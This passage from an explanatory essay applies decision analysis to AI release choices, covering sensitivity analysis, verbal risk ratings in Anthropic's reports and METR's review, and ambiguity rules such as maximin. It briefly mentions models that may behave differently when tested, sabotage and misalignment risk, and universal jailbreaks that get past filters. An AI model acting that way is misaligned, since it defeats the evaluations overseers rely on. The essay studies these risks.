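Analysts often draw one-way results as a tornado diagram, with a bar for each input and the longest bar at the top. Borgonovo, Baucells and colleagues (2025), in *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling*, warn that these diagrams usually assume that the result only rises or only falls as an input increases. In their example, a standard test function with three inputs, setting any one input to either end of its range leaves the result unchanged, so the diagram is blank even though all three inputs matter. A developer that tested only a one-week and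 a one-year partner stage could likewise miss that three months is better than both.

### Changing several inputs together

If all four inputs in the table take their less favourable values at once, partners first leads by $2.75 billion. Four inputs with two values each make 16 combinations. The one-way analysis covers five of them, including the one where every input is at its best guess, and general access leads in all five. Partners first leads in six of the other eleven.

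The problem gets worse with more inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, calculate that changing ten inputs one at a time leaves over 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. They consider the method adequate only for linear models, where the effect of changing one input doesn't depend on the others. The developer's model isn't linear, because it multiplies probabilities by losses.

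A joint sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs together, usually by running the model on hundreds or thousands of combinations. The combinations have to reflect how the inputs are related. In the virus example, the attackers who get past the safeguards are also the ones most likely to make the virus work. Allowing for this raised the misuse risk from 0.04 to 0.18 points. General access is then worth only about $1 billion, and partners first is worth about $8 billion.

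Connections between inputs can also make a ranking more stable than it looks. If the AI model turns out to be more capable than expected, both its benefits and its risks may double. All the net values then double and general access keeps its rank, whereas doubling the risks alone would have produced a tie. *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) warns that treating connected inputs as independent can give highly misleading results.

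Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applied joint analysis to four release policies. With Commey's illustrative baseline numbers, the best policy was to give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards came a close second. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs:

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best |
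|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey says these shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on how wide a range the analyst allows for each input. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The conditions under which a policy is best are more informative. With the original ranges, controlled access was best in only 2.5% of combinations when misuse by opportunistic attackers was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

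### A checklist for someone else's model

Sensitivity analysis tests a model's numbers, but a reader also needs to check for five common faults in how the analyst built it.

*A missing option* can change the answer, so it helps to check whether the analysis omits a workable middle course or compares a favoured option only with ones nobody would choose. If the developer's analyst had left out the partners-first option, general access would have seemed best up to k = 4 instead of k = 2. HM Treasury guards against one version of this problem by requiring officials to keep "business as usual" on every shortlist.

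Listing what the analyst compared each benefit and each harm with will show whether the baseline shifts. In the earlier example of a group making a virus, the new model added nine times as much risk when compared with having no AI as when compared with everything else available. Using the larger figure for misuse while still comparing benefits with the next-best model would change the net value of general access from $15 billion to −$17 billion.

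Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how much the baseline matters. They estimate that public access to a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skill would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, compared with a world without AI. By the same method, older models that never completed a simulated attack on a company network would add $49.9 billion, so the newer model adds $18 billion beyond them. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level if the baseline is a world without AI, or about 5.6% if the baseline is the older models.

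Drug companies have a similar choice of baseline. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* reports that industry-funded trials more often compare a new treatment with a placebo than with a drug already known to work.

Counting benefits and harms over different periods can change which option ranks first, so each figure needs a start and end date. An advocate of open weights might count two years of benefits, because the files stay in circulation, but only one year of harm. Open weights would then score +$20 billion and rank first. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a related mismatch in their own work, which compares a year's harm from many small crimes with a $1 billion threshold that California law applies to single incidents.

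Signs of *false precision* include more digits than the evidence can support and results without ranges. The $67.9 billion estimate depends on a figure for global cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the result between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. Anterola and colleagues report this range and base their firmest conclusion only on all of it being above $1 billion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) avoids false precision by labeling its 75% chance of catastrophe as part of a scenario, not an estimate, and repeating the analysis with 25%.

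Assumptions chosen after the result is known are the hardest fault to see in a finished document. One sign is a range that stops just short of a break-even value, such as a test of misuse risk up to 0.07 points when the ranking changes at 0.08. Another is a series of drafts in which every revision helps the same option. Saltelli and colleagues note that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs because an honest range for the result would be embarrassingly wide.

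Some evidence of this comes from medicine. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* describes a review of 8,192 studies of what treatments cost for each extra year of healthy life. The estimated cost was below $50,000 in 78.7% of industry-funded studies and 65.4% of the others. Companies may have funded studies of better treatments, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone adjusted the assumptions. An AI developer could reduce such suspicion by recording its inputs and ranges with an outsider before calculating the ranking.

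### What "go" and "no go" leave out

If the analyst reported only "go" for general access, the developer's managers wouldn't know that partners first was a close second, or that it would win if the expected losses were more than twice the estimates. They also wouldn't know the cost of choosing wrong, which is $3 billion for partners first if k is really 1 and $9 billion for general access if k is really 5.

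"No go" is even less informative, because it could mean sealing the model, using it internally or releasing it to partners first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the leading developers' safety frameworks cover whether to deploy a model but not the order in which people get it. In their mathematical model of a contest between attackers and defenders, giving defenders the new AI model first works better than releasing it to everyone or withholding it from everyone. They point out that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

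Managers can also use the break-even values to set a condition for approval. The misuse risk of 0.04 points assumes that safeguards fail to stop 10% of the groups trying to build a virus with the model's help. General access stops being the best option at 0.08 points, which corresponds to a failure rate of 20%. The managers could approve general access only if testers find good evidence that the failure rate is well below 20%, and otherwise start with partners.

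## Inputs that cannot be estimated and what analysts use instead

The calculations so far have used one figure for each input, regardless of the evidence for it. Testers can measure how often people get past the hypothetical developer's filters, but nobody has a way to measure how often a release will lead a rival to speed up its own work. Before relying on the ranking, an analyst should sort the inputs by how well they can be estimated.

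Developers can measure some inputs. For others, informed people give estimates that agree closely enough to use. For a third group, the evidence supports only a limit, such as "no more than 1 in 1,000". For the rest, nobody can defend any figure. How closely estimates must agree depends on the decision. Two estimates that differ by a factor of three can still be close enough if both fall on the same side of the break-even value.

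| Input | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users, running costs | Measured | The developer has records |
| How often testers get past the filters | Measured | Testers can repeat the attempt |
| Value of preventing a death | Usable agreement | US agencies use about $10 million or somewhat more, and the best option changes only above $20 million or below about $3 million |
| What users gain over the next-best model | Usable agreement, for everyday uses | Users can compare models they have tried |
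| Misuse risk | Limit only | Nobody has yet used AI to kill a million people |
| How often the model misbehaves in real use | Limit only | Models may behave differently when tested |
| How rivals respond to a release | No defensible estimate | Their plans are secret |
| Catastrophes missing from the list | No defensible estimate | Nobody has imagined them |
| How much future generations count | No defensible estimate | People disagree about values, and evidence can't settle it |

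### Upper bounds

The analyst needs only an upper bound if the preferred option is still best at that bound. For example, if the misuse risk under general access is certainly below 0.08 percentage points, general access is better than starting with partners, whether the true figure is 0.07 or 0.007.

A bound on risk has to cover every route to the harm. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer forbidden questions across a whole subject. Anthropic once estimated that the public would have access to a highly effective one on at most one day in every five to ten. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no such day in the previous six months. During those months, however, its biological-weapons filters were off for about 50,000 contractors, who needed no jailbreak. The bound on jailbreaks may well have been right, but it didn't cover this failure of the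 filters.

Multiplying upper bounds can also make an estimate far too cautious. If an analyst doubles each of the last four probabilities in the virus chain to be safe, the misuse risk becomes 16 times as high, and keeping the model internal becomes the best option. Each doubled figure might be a fair upper limit, but all four are much less likely to be that high at once.

### Capability thresholds

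In 2024 Koessler and colleagues argued for testing what a model can do instead of relying on estimates of the risk it poses. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, while a capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do unless the developer adds safeguards. They thought risk thresholds were better in principle, but that risk estimates were too unreliable to base decisions on. They advised companies to set risk thresholds, work out which capabilities would push the risk past them, and then mainly test for those. Risk thresholds would inform decisions at first, and could be used more directly if the estimates improved.

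The estimates haven't improved enough for that. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed estimating likelihood and deciding how much risk to accept among the field's open problems. Capability tests, which were supposed to be easier, have also begun to lose their usefulness.

To justify a capability threshold, analysts need to know how skill translates into harm. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times. How much a 2.8-fold increase would change the chance of an attack depends on how skilled the attackers are and how much they need hands-on experience. Anthropic is unsure about the first and says experts disagree about the second. It gave Opus 4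 stricter safeguards anyway, because it couldn't rule out the need for them.

Thresholds also stop being useful once models pass the tests. Anthropic treated a score below 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks as evidence that a model couldn't match an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, and it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in another set. Because most of its tests could no longer rule out that ability, Anthropic relied mainly on asking its staff.

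### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months. It reported that none thought so, and it rated the risk from automated research "very low".

METR found that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Five of the 16 respondents first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but one never answered the question directly. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but following up only on the worrying answers can shift a survey's results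 in only one direction.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's overall argument, which tried to rule out only the full automation of research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. This is a problem for release decisions, because a developer has no record of public use before it releases a model. Model 2 may never have one, because Anthropic doesn't plan to release it.

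By August Anthropic had a new test, which thezvi describes, of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is better evidence than the survey, but the 85% figure is itself a judgement.

### What "low" means

Verbal ratings let a developer report a judgement without giving a figure. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk of its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, and rated the risk for new ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. It gave no number for automated research because its staff had not agreed on a likelihood.

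Risk terms such as "low" and "very low" have no strict definition, as thezvi notes. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of a document on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had called the models' alignment risk "low", but a later section called it "very low". If the two terms had stood for, say, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the summary would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

A verbal rating can also stay the same when the risk changes a lot. In October 2025 Anthropic described the risk of misaligned actions by that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible", and four months later it used almost the same phrase for the more capable Opus 4.6. The risk could have doubled in those four months without changing the rating.

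Ratings changed for different reasons. The summer's cybersecurity incidents made Anthropic less sure of its arguments about misalignment, so it raised its misalignment rating to "low". It also went back and raised a February rating for biological weapons to "low" after discovering that the filters had been off for contractors, which meant the risk had been higher all along. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main worry in that case was that it might have made similar mistakes it hadn't found. For automated research, thezvi reports an August rating of "low", with less confidence than before. Axios quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

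In a decision model, discovering that filters were off would raise the best guess for the probability of safeguard failure, while losing a test would mainly widen the range around a guess. A one-word rating combines these two effects, so a reader can't tell which occurred.

Analysts also can't reliably add up verbal risk ratings such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic's total for misalignment risk includes deliberately engineered misalignment, which it rates "low". As thezvi points out, the total therefore can't be "very low", however strong the other arguments are.

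### Scenario ranges

Anthropic did give rough figures for new biological weapons in August. According to thezvi, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than Covid at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases it at 5–20% per decade. If there are ten such groups, the chance of use or release per decade is about 1 in 20,000 with the low figures and about 1 in 50 with the high ones, which match the lowest and highest estimates thezvi reports.

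The low and high ends differ by a factor of 400. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, according to one estimate that Anthropic cites. For a disaster ten times as costly, the expected loss would be $0.8 billion a year at the low end and $320 billion at the high end. If one company's model accounted for a tenth of this, its expected loss would be between $80 million and $32 billion a year, so a benefit of $20 billion might easily justify the risk or fall well short.

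If the low and high ends are equally likely, the average probability is about 1 in 100, because nearly all the expected harm comes from the high end. This is ten times the geometric mean of the two ends, 1 in 1,000, which an analyst might otherwise choose as a middle value.

Analysts who use a range also assume that the true value lies inside it. thezvi thinks even the high end is too low, because governments that expected to succeed would be more likely to try, and laboratories have accidentally released dangerous germs. If that is right, an analyst who tests only the two ends will miss the most important cases.

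### Leaving the input out

An analyst who can't estimate an input may leave it out, which in a sum is the same as setting it to zero. The running example leaves out rivals' responses. Immediate general access would lose its $3 billion lead if it caused rivals to add just 0.03 percentage points more risk than starting with partners would.

Anthropic acknowledges that it may be speeding up other developers but doesn't estimate by how much. Its February report calls the ways it may be doing so "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings but leaves the ratings unchanged. Without an estimate, these caveats can warn readers about the effect but can't change a ranking.

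Analyses can also leave out whole categories of harm. thezvi finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats, apparently because they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. This may be a sensible way to choose what to study first, but it is a poor way to calculate expected harm, because many smaller losses can together exceed the loss from one rare disaster.

If an analyst has no defensible figure for an input, they can leave it in the formula as a variable and report its break-even value. The managers then at least know what they are assuming about it when they choose.

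### A cost-benefit test without numbers

In Section 6.3 of its February report, Anthropic weighs its risks against its benefits in two sentences. It judges each of its main risks to be low, says its effect on other developers is hard to analyse, and concludes that its work so far has been worthwhile for society because that work keeps the company in a position to do useful things.

This follows only if "low" means an expected loss smaller than the benefit. Most people would call a 1 in 1,000 chance low, but for a $10 trillion catastrophe it means an expected loss of $10 billion. That would be worth accepting for a benefit of $20 billion but not for one of $2 billion. The determination doesn't estimate either the expected loss or the benefit. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says that automated research could put several times as much at stake as the other threats, so even a very small probability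 could mean a large expected loss.

Koessler and colleagues give "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as an example of a threshold stated in words, and say such thresholds seem to be very uncommon in regulation. Anthropic's reasoning is close to this rule. That reasoning covers everything the company does, so analysts can't use it to determine whether releasing a particular model to everyone was better than releasing it to partners first.

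According to a footnote, Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when deciding which threats deserve the most attention. It could publish similar estimates alongside its conclusion about whether its work passes the test. In August it again concluded that it did, despite the higher rating for misalignment. Without estimates of the risk or the benefit, outsiders can't tell how much closer it came to failing.

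One trade-off in the February report is that stronger filters against new biological weapons would also block some useful life sciences research. Anthropic says it isn't clear that any way of making the risk very low would be worth losing that research. It is hard to see how anyone could settle this without at least rough figures for the research lost and the attacks prevented.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

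Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that compares a risk estimate with a limit is more likely to act on the estimate and can direct its safety spending more consistently. But they also argue that risk is extremely hard to estimate, and that a limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

The August report is good evidence for publishing numbers. Because Anthropic gave figures for each step towards a new biological weapon, thezvi could ask how many groups it had in mind, how many attempts each could make, and why accidental release seemed so unlikely. Anthropic can answer those questions and change the figures. But when thezvi says that the risk of misalignment might be "medium" and not "low", it isn't clear how much thezvi and Anthropic disagree.

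People may repeat a number and forget where it came from. For example, the August report's estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee, but anyone who sees only "10%" in a summary may imagine a study behind it. Ratings expressed in words can mislead in the same way. In February's summary, the "very low" rating for automated research looked as solid as the others, although it rested mainly on 16 people's answers to a badly designed question.

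Rough numbers seem better than words for comparing options, provided the analyst gives a range and explains where it came from. An error of the same size under every option, as a bad guess about unimagined catastrophes might be, doesn't change the ranking. Comparing a rough number with a fixed limit is riskier, because an estimate of 0.9 in 10,000 falls within a limit of 1 in 10,000 even if the true figure could easily be ten times higher.

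Rough numbers help least when the ranking of options depends on an input that nobody can defend a range for, such as how rivals will respond. Two analysts could choose different figures that both seem reasonable, and that choice would in effect decide which option each recommends.

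## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be defended

Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. An input is ambiguous if the analyst cannot defend any single probability for it. The standard example is an urn from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are green or blue, but nobody knows how many there are of each. Someone draws one ball, and you win $10 if you bet correctly. Siniscalchi, in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, compares four bets:

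| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Green | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or blue | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Green or blue | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on green, and on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning. But no single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who would rather bet on red than on green must think red is more likely. Blue wins in both of the other bets, so someone who prefers "green or blue" must think green is more likely than red.

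Ellsberg didn't run the experiment, but other researchers later did and found the same pattern. Ellsberg thought many reasonable people choose this way deliberately. They act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect it.

Some economists deny that ambiguity exists, because any choice reveals a probability. For example, a developer that picks general access acts as if k, the factor by which true expected losses exceed the estimates, is between 0.29 and 2. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) replies that someone could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can usually put limits on a probability, even if they can't say where between the limits it lies.

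### Applying the rules to the five options

Suppose the invented developer's analyst is confident that k is between 0.1 and 10 but can't say how likely any value in that range is. The table shows net values in billions of dollars.

| Option | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Internal only | 1.9 | 1 | −8 | −1.7 | 24.1 |
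| Partners first | 13.8 | 12 | −6 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| General access now | 19.5 | 15 | −30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Open weights now | 26 | −10 | −370 | −118 | 370 |

With the single estimate k = 1, general access is best. Other rules use the whole table. Let V(a, k) be the net value of option a for a given k.

To take an expected value over a spread of estimates, the analyst gives each k a weight w(k), with the weights summing to 1, and picks the option with the highest Σ w(k) × V(a, k). With equal weights, the best option is partners first, with an expected value of $6.6 billion.

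Under maximin, the analyst picks the option whose worst result is least bad, which is the one with the highest minₖ V(a, k). That option is sealing, because its worst result is zero and every other option could lose money.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available for the same k:

R(a, k) = max_b V(b, k) − V(a, k)

The analyst finds each option's largest regret and picks the option with the smallest one, which here is partners first. Its largest regret is $12.2 billion, which arises if k is 0.1, because open weights would then have been worth $26 billion and partners first $13.8 billion.

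Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, apply the maximin idea to probabilities. The decision-maker keeps a set C of probability distributions that the evidence allows, works out each option's expected utility under all of them, and judges the option by the lowest:

min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

This rule accounts for the choices in Ellsberg's urn. The lowest expected winnings are $3.33 for red, compared with nothing for green, and $6.67 for "green or blue", compared with $3.33 for "red or blue". If k measures errors in the catastrophe probabilities, each column of the developer's table corresponds to one distribution in C, so the rule again favours sealing.

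Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on people's preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for expected utility. They weaken the independence condition, so that a preference between two gambles must stay the same only when both are mixed with the same certain outcome. They also assume that people never dislike a hedge. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on green or blue has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the split between green and blue in the urn. A person who dislikes ambiguity may prefer the coin toss to either bet alone.

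Judging an option only by its lowest expected utility is the most pessimistic version of the rule. Siniscalchi describes a milder version that gives weight α to the lowest expected utility and 1 − α to the highest. Partners first is the best option for any α between about 0.19 and 0.70. Under a rule from the economist Truman Bewley, one option ranks above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. This rule eliminates internal use, which is worse than partners first in every column, but does not rank the other four options against each other.

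Robust decision making is a procedure that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy. The analyst decides what performance is acceptable, runs the model for many combinations of inputs, and finds the conditions under which each option fails. The analyst then tries to improve the options and tests them again. Suppose an option is acceptable if it comes within $15 billion of the best one. The partners-first option passes for every k from 0.1 to 10. General access fails when k is above 7, sealing fails when k is below 1, and open weights fail when k is above about 0.7.

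### Where the rules go wrong

Maximin gives the worst case the same influence however unlikely it is. The developer would seal the model even if k = 10 had a one-in-a-million chance, and would give up about $15 billion if the original estimates were right. Sunstein points out that this objection assumes a known probability, whereas maximin is proposed for cases without one. But the objection still applies if the analyst knows that the probability is small without knowing how small.

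In the developer's table, maximin also depends entirely on the highest plausible k, because no option gains value as k rises. If that value were 6 instead of 10, partners first would win. If it were 1.5, general access would win. So someone has to defend the choice of 10, which may be as hard as defending a probability.

Maximin gives even worse guidance when applied to outcomes instead of expected values. A catastrophe could happen under all five options, even sealing, so the worst outcome is a million deaths whatever the developer does. If the benefits still count, maximin selects open weights, because a million deaths with $30 billion of benefits is better than a million deaths with none.

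Minimax regret accounts for forgone benefits, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option it selects. Suppose a manager suggests publishing the weights together with the training data and code, with a benefit of $50 billion and an estimated loss of $50 billion. The net value of this option is $45 billion if k is 0.1, zero if k is 1, and −$450 billion if k is 10.

| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
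|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 26 | 45 |
| Internal only | 24.1 | 43.1 |
| Partners first | 12.2 | 31.2 |
| General access now | 30 | 30 |
| Open weights now | 370 | 370 |
| Weights, data and code | – | 450 |

Adding the new option makes the developer switch from partners first to general access, even though neither of those options has changed and the new one has the largest regret of all. A manager who wanted general access could get it by adding a reckless option to the list.

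It is also unclear whether minimax regret is a cautious rule. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might do nothing, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to animals −5. Adding the chemical has the smaller maximum regret, 5 against 7, but its worst case is worse, −17 against −12, because the lake could die anyway. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he would not add it.

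Equal weighting is a probability judgement, even though it seems neutral, and Sunstein calls the principle behind it "essentially arbitrary". Because net value changes in proportion to k, expected net value depends only on the average k. Giving 0.1, 1 and 10 equal weight therefore produces the same result as using the single estimate k = 3.7.

The result also depends on how the analyst expresses the same lack of knowledge about k. If the analyst treats every k from 0.1 to 10 as equally likely, the average k is about 5 and partners first is best. The analyst could instead treat every value of 1/k, the factor by which the estimates overstate the losses, as equally likely. That factor also runs from 0.1 to 10, but the average k is then only about 0.47, and general access is best.

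Working out break-even values for the weights is more useful. If k is either 1 or 10, general access is best when the chance that k is 10 is below one in nine, partners first is best when it is between one in nine and two in three, and sealing is best when it is above two in three.

Some regulators ask for a safety margin instead. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include one when they apply their risk thresholds, but that developers often leave it out. Choosing a margin also means choosing a value of k. A developer that tripled its estimated losses before ranking the options would be using k = 3, and would start with partners.

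### When expected losses have no limit

Even an analyst who sticks to expected utility may find that the answer depends on the worst cases. Weitzman's "dismal theorem", proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), shows how this can happen.

In his main example, growth in people's consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a known average, but its spread has to be estimated from a limited number of observations. Allowing for every possible spread turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has fat tails, so the probability of an extreme loss falls much more slowly as the loss gets larger.

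Weitzman then asks how much consumption people would give up today for one more certain unit in the future. The answer is proportional to the expected value of e^(−μY), where Y is the growth in the logarithm of consumption and μ is the same as in the Ramsey formula. As futures get worse, e^(−μY) grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected value is infinite. No amount of data solves this problem, because almost none of the observations will be of extreme disasters, and the tail stays fat.

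Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally, and gets a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. He ties that minimum to how much people would pay to avoid extinction or the collapse of civilisation. If μ is 2 and this value is about 100 times a person's consumption, similar to ordinary estimates for a single life, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. If the value is ten times higher, the minimum is about 0.1%. The answer can depend heavily on this minimum, and nobody knows how to set it.

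Weitzman also thought his result made a special rule for ambiguity unnecessary in such cases, because people who maximize expected utility are already very averse to unknown tails. The result applies only to losses that could spread to almost everything people value, so it would matter for an AI system that might end human control of the world economy, but not for one that could at worst help criminals steal a few billion dollars.

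The running example assumes that a catastrophe kills exactly one million people, which is a stricter limit on the loss than Weitzman's. General access then adds 500 expected deaths. The next table also includes catastrophes that kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or all eight billion people. Its probabilities are invented, and it assumes that the larger disasters raise every option's expected loss in the same proportion.

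| Chance of each larger catastrophe, compared with the one before | Expected deaths added by general access | Implied k | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twentieth | About 960 | 1.9 | General access |
| A tenth | 2,400 | 4.8 | Partners first |
| A fifth | 13,900 | 27.8 | Sealed |

The developer cannot determine from existing data which row is right. In the first row, the total would stay below 1,000 even with no limit on the number of deaths. The totals in the other two rows are finite only because the table stops at eight billion deaths. Someone who counts future generations would have to set the limit much higher, and in the last row each tenfold increase in deaths adds twice as much to the total as the one before it.

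### The case for precaution

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended maximin for a narrower set of cases. Sunstein quotes his example of a choice between two options. The first gets you either $100 or shot, and the second gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner builds on conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and recommends avoiding the worst case when:

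- nobody has reliable probabilities
- people care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the rejected options could lead to unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule of this kind captures what people mean by precaution. It describes several navigation practices that it says fit people's intuitions better.

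Sunstein thinks the second condition makes the argument too easy. People should avoid an unknown chance of disaster if doing so costs almost nothing, but in real disputes the cautious option is usually expensive. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general. A society that spent heavily to remove every hazard with an unknown chance of catastrophe might have nothing left to address a hazard with a 90% chance of causing serious but lesser harm. He also notes that maximin's defenders used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

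Sunstein still supports some precaution. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues for guarding against worst cases, partly because people sometimes underestimate the expected harm from a catastrophe and because politicians delay when the burdens come now and the benefits much later. In his 2024 paper, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and what people lose by avoiding that worst case. Analysts can often answer both questions without a probability. He concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be unwise.

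The invented developer's choice doesn't fit Gardiner's conditions well. Sealing the model gives up benefits worth billions of dollars and doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, because other developers' models still leave a 1.00% chance of catastrophe. The argument is much stronger for a government or group of governments that could stop every developer from building a particularly dangerous kind of system, since that might remove the worst case.

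But holding a model back can also carry catastrophic risk. The model might have helped security teams stop an attack on power grids or scientists contain an epidemic. Suppose that, in the worst case, sealing the model adds 0.10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe because defenders don't have it. The worst result is then −$10 billion for sealing and −$6 billion for partners first, so maximin favours partners first. If the analyst counts any imaginable disaster, precaution can forbid both releasing and withholding the model. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic helps only if the analyst applies the same standard to both options.

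*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance justifies precaution better than dislike of ambiguity does. On this view, people may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities, so a cautious developer would have no reason to relax just because it had a reliable estimate of k.

### Gambling with everyone's lives

Some people object that a company has no right to take such risks, whatever the result of the calculation. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares OpenAI's chief executive to a taxi driver at an opening drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and you would refuse. Häggström argues that AI companies should show even more restraint than the driver, because they are risking eight billion lives,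 nobody can reliably estimate the probability, and, unlike the driver, they don't ask the people they put at risk.

Häggström would accept a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of human extinction, but he points out that even a 1 in a million chance means 8,000 expected deaths from a single product. He puts the current risk from AI development in double-digit percentages, and says that developers must convincingly show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. He thinks they have not done this, and that continuing to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees is morally impermissible.

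The jump in the taxi example fails a cost-benefit test even if consent is ignored. With four people in the car, it causes 0.04 expected deaths, which at $10 million per life is a cost of $400,000 to save five minutes. The example therefore doesn't show that consent matters separately from the size of the risk. Consent makes a difference when the benefits exceed the expected harm but some of the people at risk haven't agreed to the risk and may not even use the product.

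The best reply is that no option has everyone's consent. If the company holds a model back, patients who might have benefited haven't agreed to that either, and everyone remains exposed to disease, war and other developers' models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because so many other things threaten humanity and AI might help with them. Häggström himself accepts that giving everyone a veto would rule out any project that affects many people. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

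I think this reply refutes the claim that lack of consent alone rules out every release, but not the claim that companies shouldn't be the ones deciding.

A public body would still have to compare the options, and the size of the risk would matter. In the running example, general access adds about a 1 in 16 million chance of death for the average person, which is small compared with the risks that drivers impose on pedestrians without asking. A 1% chance of extinction would be far more serious.

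Häggström also warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's 2% to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total below 2% over 35 releases, each would have to stay below about 0.06%. A company can't enforce such a limit alone, because its competitors' releases add to the same total.

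## Testing, staging and waiting when the choice can be revised

So far the invented developer has picked one option and kept to it all year. A real developer can test its model before choosing, watch what happens after a limited release, and change course. Analysts use backward induction to value an option that allows this. They start with the last decision and work out the best choice for each thing the developer might know by then. They then use the values of those choices to compare the options at the previous decision.

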